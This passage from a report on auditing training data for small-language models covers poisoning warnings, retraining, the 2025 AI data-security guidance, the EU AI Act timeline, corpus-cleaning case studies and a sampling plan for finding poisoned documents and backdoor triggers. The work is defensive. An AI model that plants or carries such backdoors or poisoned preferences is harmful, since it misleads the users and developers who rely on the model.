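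If a hub discovers a poisoned dataset and publishes a warning, people who use a model trained on that dataset can't tell that the warning applies to them unless the model's page names the dataset, and most pages name none. Other publishers may have merged the dataset into larger collections under new names. Jewitt and colleagues found that only about 6% of applications kept the copyright notice of a model they used, even where the model had a proper one. Developers would probably pass on poisoning warnings even less often, because no licence requires them to.

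Developers who do get the warning have no simple patch to install. Deleting the poisoned documents keeps them out of the next model's training but doesn't change the current model. Graf and colleagues note that a developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. Extra training can weaken a backdoor, but the developer has to know what the backdoor does and can't easily prove that it is gone.

Small teams have an advantage in recovering from poisoned data. A team that has continued training an open model on 50,000 documents can remove the bad ones and repeat that stage with fairly little compute, provided it kept the original model and the settings it used. Saving a copy of the model before adding each new source would reduce the compute further, because the team could restart from the last clean copy. If the poison was in the original model's data, however, the team has to wait for that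 model's developer to fix it or choose another model.

### The 2025 security guidance

Six agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the joint guidance on AI data security cited throughout this section. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, which encourages defence contractors, operators of critical infrastructure and similar organisations to review the guidance. The guidance creates no legal duties.

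Besides hashes, signatures and logs, NSA and its partners have recommendations for anyone who takes in outside data:

- Check the dataset for malicious or inaccurate material as far as possible, then sign it on arrival.
- Don't store suspicious data.
- Save every lasting change as a new entry and document what changed.
- Consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data or models are free of known compromised data.

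If a small team signs data on arrival, any later difference must have arisen while the data was in the team's custody. The advice against storing suspicious data makes sense for the training corpus, but an auditor should keep a separate copy because the attacker's wording can help find related documents.

Because of the word "known", a supplier who has never looked for poison can sign the certificate truthfully. Users of the data would learn more by asking what checks the supplier ran, in which languages, and how many test documents those checks caught. A large company can require these answers in a contract, but a volunteer group downloading a free dataset has nobody to negotiate with.

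### European rules

Two articles of the EU's AI Act cover the quality and security of training data for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 10 requires developers to manage their data properly, which includes tracking where it came from and how they collected it. The data must also be as free of errors as possible for its purpose. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect attacks, including data poisoning.

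Neither article sets a sample size or a detection rate, unlike China's sampling rule. A fixed number would be easier to enforce, but it might encourage developers to do only the minimum.

Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed both in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the amendment did not delay the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models. The table shows the position in late 2026, as described in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

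| Requirement | Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 10 and 15 | Developers of high-risk systems for hiring, credit, education and similar uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15 | Makers of products such as medical devices and toys that contain high-risk AI | From 2 August 2028 |
| Public summary of training data | Providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

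Legal 500 adds that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Some systems could therefore stay in use for years without meeting the requirements of Articles 10 and 15, although separate rules apply to those intended for public authorities.

For now, the training-data summary is the only one of these requirements that can help an outside auditor. In the European Commission's template, providers name the main public datasets they used. For web pages they collected themselves, large providers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. An auditor can check the summary for a suspect website or dataset and, if it appears, test the model on its contents.

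The summary doesn't include individual pages, hashes or crawl dates, so it can't show which version of a site a provider used. If an attacker spread 250 documents across many minor sites, or left them as comments on large ones, the documents would not stand out in it. A website that supplies most of the text in a small language may also be missing, because the list ranks domains against the whole crawl rather than within each language.

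## How small teams have checked their data, with a worked audit plan

A small team can't run every check described so far, so it has to choose. Several teams working on less common languages have published what they did. Most were looking for junk or propaganda rather than backdoors, but they were also short of time and of people to read the data.

### TildeOpen and the removal of Russian propaganda

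Tilde, a language technology company in Latvia, built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Its developers combined existing collections such as FineWeb2 and CulturaX rather than crawling the web themselves.

*TildeOpen LLM* describes how the model's developers cleaned this text. They examined the 300 most common web domains in each language, around 10,000 in total, and found unsafe sites and poor machine translation. They then removed whole sources, using public blocklists and their own. The lists included Russian outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The developers considered removing these sites a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

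To remove duplicates, they first deleted repeated lines, then used a program called Onion to compare paragraphs. It marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared before, and a document as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates.

The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda, so the developers sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together in documents. A cluster about football, for example, might have the keywords "goal", "match" and "coach". They deleted the clusters whose keywords were about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. One person can go through 200 keyword lists in a day.

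One reason they give is the Pravda network, whose false claims ten leading chatbots repeated in about a third of their answers in a NewsGuard audit. The audit is weak support for filtering training data, since chatbots can pick up such claims through search. Their stronger reason is that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to 15 years in prison and the law effectively bans dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects is therefore likely to be one-sided even when no propagandist wrote it.

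The paper mainly measures how well the model handles language. In Latvian, it made fewer than one error per 100 words, compared with about three for EuroLLM, another European model, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The developers also tested memorisation by giving the model the first half of each of 965 training documents, and it rarely reproduced the second half. One document it partly reproduced, an Estonian medical text, appeared in the training data at least five times (three in the Estonian collection and two among the translations), so copies can survive even careful deduplication.

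The developers did not measure whether removing propaganda changed the model's answers. They ran no test of political bias and could not afford to train a second full-size model without the filter. They acknowledge that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They also note that the standard bias benchmarks don't cover Latvian, Lithuanian or most of the model's other languages.

A smaller comparison would have needed much less compute. In *Mangosteen*, Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) tested each step of their Thai curation pipeline by training a 124-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. Tilde could have trained two such models on Russian text, one with the deleted clusters and one without, and compared the probabilities they assigned to statements about the war. Models that small can't answer questions well, but Graf and colleagues detected planted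 preferences in even smaller ones by comparing probabilities.

### What a topic filter removes

Deleting whole topics also deletes legitimate text. A cluster about the war would probably include reporting by exiled Russian journalists and Russian-speaking Ukrainians, and a cluster about LGBT subjects would include what gay Russians write about their own lives. Tilde's developers admit that their strict filtering of Russian may have removed forums and other public discussion that carry cultural nuance.

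*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much legitimate text a topic filter could delete. The team used four search engines to look up twenty narratives common in Russian state media, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe, in nine languages. Trained annotators then judged whether each of 2,183 pages supported the narrative. Among the Russian pages, 36% did. The rest, nearly two-thirds, covered the same subjects without supporting the narrative, and a topic filter would probably have deleted many of them. The proportion may be different in a raw crawl, since search engines favour some sites and nearly half of the queries used neutral wording.

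A blocklist keeps unlisted sites' coverage of a topic, but it misses any propaganda on those sites. Tonneau and colleagues combined four public lists of propaganda sites and found that the lists caught only 35% of the pages that supported a propaganda narrative. Of the pages the lists flagged, 43% supported one. The lists worked far better in Russian (an F1 of 64 out of 100) than in German (7).

The lists missed 251 supporting pages, 69% of which were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were harming Europe. Many developers would want to keep an article like that, so the low recall partly reflects a broad definition of support.

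### Scoring each document instead

A Ukrainian team of about 15 volunteers tried to judge documents individually when building Lapa, a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained further on 35 billion tokens. In dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*, project leader Yuriy Paniv says they started with propaganda narratives that fact-checkers had already labelled and paired with rebuttals, and used other models to generate similar pairs. They then developed a classifier to score every text and deleted those it classified as propaganda. Scoring the texts for propaganda and general quality took just over two months, about twice as long as planned.

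This method can in principle delete a propagandist's article about the war and keep a historian's, but the two are hard for classifiers to tell apart. The best model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 of 73, and smaller models often flagged a page just for discussing the subject.

According to the release page for Lapa LLM, its filtering was effective in tests on propaganda questions. In an outside test with much less favourable results, Kamińska and Klynina (2026, *Friend or Foe?*) asked four related models to divide 100% between a factual position and a Russian narrative on each of ten subjects, including the massacre at Bucha and the 2014 annexation of Crimea. When the questions were in Russian and asked for a careful analysis, Lapa gave the factual position an average of 50.5%. The original Gemma gave it 70%, and Saiga, a version of Gemma adapted for Russian, gave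 it 78%.

This doesn't show that the filter failed. Ten questions are very few, and a forced percentage is a poor measure of how a model will answer users. In one answer, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian national identity was much stronger than the evidence against it, then gave that position 35%. Asked the same question conversationally, it gave 75%. Lapa also differs from Gemma in its tokens and fine-tuning, so the test can't isolate the effect of filtering.

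Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga may have done better because its Russian training text contained more rebuttals of these narratives, but they did not check the training data. If they are right, deleting everything on a disputed subject could make a model worse at resisting propaganda about it, because it would also remove the rebuttals. A team that filters by topic should at least look for rebuttals and put them back.

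### Text from people the organisers know

Some communities write new text themselves instead of filtering web pages, so they know who wrote each sentence. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a project run by speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. An administrator uploads English sentences, 77 translators put them into Hula, and four reviewers approve the translations or ask for changes. The translators all belong to an existing WhatsApp group, and the reviewers are that group's administrators. The system records who edited what and when, and the technology has cost less than $20.

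If a translator was dishonest, the reviewers could find everything that person had submitted. An outsider would first have to join a group whose members know one another. A false claim would also be hard to add unnoticed, because each translation has to match an English sentence the administrator chose, but a translator could still use an odd word consistently as a trigger. The reviewers approved 91% of the sentences on the first attempt, which Olewale and colleagues take as a sign of quality. It could also mean that the reviewers were lenient, since nobody checked their decisions independently.

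Mutisya, Mugane and colleagues did include such a check in *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026). They paid more than 100 contributors, and the project has produced 601,000 approved sentences in nine African languages. A second contributor reviewed each sentence, and a language expert then reviewed a random 10% of those that passed. The experts accepted 99.7% of the Somali sentences but only 75.2% of the Kamba ones. If the sample was representative, the 89,504 approved Kamba sentences include about 20,000 that no expert has reviewed and that an expert would reject. The experts were checking grammar, spelling and style, so these figures don't show how many poisoned sentences the first reviewers would catch.

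Knowing the contributors doesn't help much if one person recruits them and checks all their work. *ELR-1000* (2025) describes a collection of traditional recipes in endangered Indigenous languages of India. One local coordinator for each language recruited 30 to 50 women and checked every recipe they submitted. This was a practical way to reach first-time digital workers in rural areas, but a dishonest or careless coordinator could have accepted bad data. Having a second person read even a few dozen recipes would have reduced that risk with little extra work.

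These collections are also far too small to pretrain a model. The Hula corpus has 12,124 sentence pairs with a median length of eight words, so it is about as long as one novel. In an audit, it may be most useful as trusted text to compare with a crawl, since the word-frequency checks described earlier need a clean reference that isn't religious.

### The cheap steps in a plan for two reviewers

Suppose a team wants to train an open model further on 400,000 web documents in a small language. It has two reviewers who can read the language and together have time to read 4,800 documents, which at two minutes per document is two weeks of full-time work for each. These numbers are invented, as are the numbers and locations of the poisoned documents below.

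This budget is generous by current standards. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual web corpus, speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 documents each, averaging 348 per language. A random sample of 348 documents from this team's corpus would have about a 20% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents.

Before reading anything closely, the team should take four cheaper steps, which also help it decide what to read:

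1. List the sources. For every document, the team records the collection and version it came from, who compiled that collection, the web address and the crawl date. It also notes how many times training will repeat the document.
2. Check the hashes. The team compares its files with the publisher's hashes, if there are any, then saves a copy with its own hash.
3. Review the domains. Like Tilde, the team opens the 300 largest sites, which takes about ten hours at two minutes each. It also looks for smaller sites that have changed owners, appeared suddenly or let anyone comment.
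4. Count duplicates before deleting them. The team lists the passages and phrases that recur most often and the sites they come from.

Only some of this work requires a speaker of the language, but local knowledge makes the domain review more useful. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues found that the Thai part of FineWeb2 still contained text from gambling sites, which are illegal in Thailand, and trained their own filter to remove it. At this stage, the team should mark doubtful sites instead of deleting them. Kargaran and colleagues did the same because the blocklist they used had too many false positives.

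A method from *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) may save time on the duplicate count. It trains a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, on a sample of the corpus and sorts the resulting tokens by subject. A tokenizer repeatedly joins pieces of text that often occur together, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, researchers noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam, pornography or gambling sites. Most tokenizers don't join separate words in languages that put spaces between them, so the team would have to change that setting or count repeated word sequences instead.

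### How to divide the reading

By the sampling formula given earlier, a random sample of 4,800 documents from the whole corpus has about a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents. If only 25 are poisoned, the chance is about 26%.

The team can improve on this if it has some idea where the poison might be. Suppose the cheap steps lead it to put 40,000 documents, a tenth of the corpus, in a risky group. They come from sites with no identifiable publisher, pages with open comments, recently sold domains and sources with suspicious repetition. Suppose also that 20 of the 25 poisoned documents are in this group. If the reviewers read 3,000 documents from the risky group and 1,800 from the rest, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is

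1 − (1 − 20/40,000)^3,000 × (1 − 5/360,000)^1,800 ≈ 78%

Sampling by group is already common in corpus audits. Reviewers for *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* read 50 documents per language from each of four groups of crawls, divided by age and source, to see which crawls had the best text. Here, by contrast, the team deliberately reads more from one group.

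This helps only if the team has chosen the right group. The table shows the chance of drawing at least one of the 25 poisoned documents.

| Location of the poison | 4,800 from the whole corpus | 3,000 risky and 1,800 others | All 4,800 from the risky group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in the risky group, 5 elsewhere | 26% | 78% | 91% |
| Spread evenly through the corpus | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| None in the risky group | 26% | 12% | 0% |

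If the poison is spread evenly, the team loses nothing by concentrating on the risky group, which makes up a tenth of the corpus. The mixed plan does better than a uniform sample whenever that group holds more than a tenth of the poison, and worse only if an attacker has mostly avoided the places that look risky. That possibility is a good reason to read some of the rest of the corpus, even though reading only the risky group gives the highest figure in the table.

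The assumption that a tenth of the corpus holds 80% of the poison is optimistic. In Tonneau and colleagues' test, the blocklists flagged 15% of the pages, which included 35% of those that supported propaganda. If the team's judgement were no better than that, the same division of reading would have about a 41% chance of including a poisoned document. That is still well above 26%, and a team that also knows about comments, domain sales and repeated text may do better than a list of websites, though nobody has measured this for poisoning.

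Concentrating on one group also leaves more uncertainty about the rest. If the reviewers find nothing, they can be 95% confident that the risky group contains fewer than about 40 poisoned documents, but the other 360,000 documents could contain up to about 600. A uniform sample with no poison found would have set the limit for the whole corpus at about 250. A team that mainly wants to find poison should concentrate on the risky group, but a team that has to certify the whole corpus to a client may prefer the uniform sample.

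### Whether the readers recognise it

Like the earlier sampling figures, these percentages hold only if reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they notice only half, the 78% falls to about 53%.

It makes more sense for the two reviewers to divide the reading, with both labeling a shared set of 200 documents chosen from outside the risky group. If both read every document, they would catch some of each other's mistakes but cover only half as many different documents. With the shared set, the chance of drawing a poisoned document stays at about 78%, and the team learns how often its reviewers disagree. The team can also mix in some poisoned documents written for the test, as suggested earlier, to measure how many each reviewer misses.

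The questions on the reading form affect how often reviewers agree. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators worked in pairs and needed a third opinion on 16% of pages overall. They needed one on 25% of pages when judging support for the claim that Russia's economy could prosper despite sanctions, and on 5% when judging support for the claim that Ukraine's army has a Nazi ideology. Reviewers will probably agree more often on "Does this page make a factual claim about a medicine?" than on "Is this page biased?"

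One poisoned document is usually enough to start a targeted search like the one in the plum jam example, which took about six hours of reading, so the reviewers should keep some time in reserve.

### Model tests at the end

Model tests come last because they require a trained model, but the team should write the questions before training starts. It can then ask both the original open model and its own model the same questions to see which bad answers its training introduced.

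A short list of questions can be enough to compare how models handle propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test from the Institute of the Estonian Language with 75 questions in three languages on 14 narratives. Some questions are neutral, others are biased, and others try to manipulate the model. The institute tested 60 models and had a Claude model score each answer from 1 to 5, with disinformation experts checking the scoring. A small team could write 30 questions about its own country's politics, health and local companies in a few days, and its two reviewers could score the answers themselves.

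To check for backdoors, the team can test any odd phrases it found while counting duplicates and reading the data as possible triggers, as described earlier. It can also run Microsoft's scanner on its model if its computers are powerful enough.
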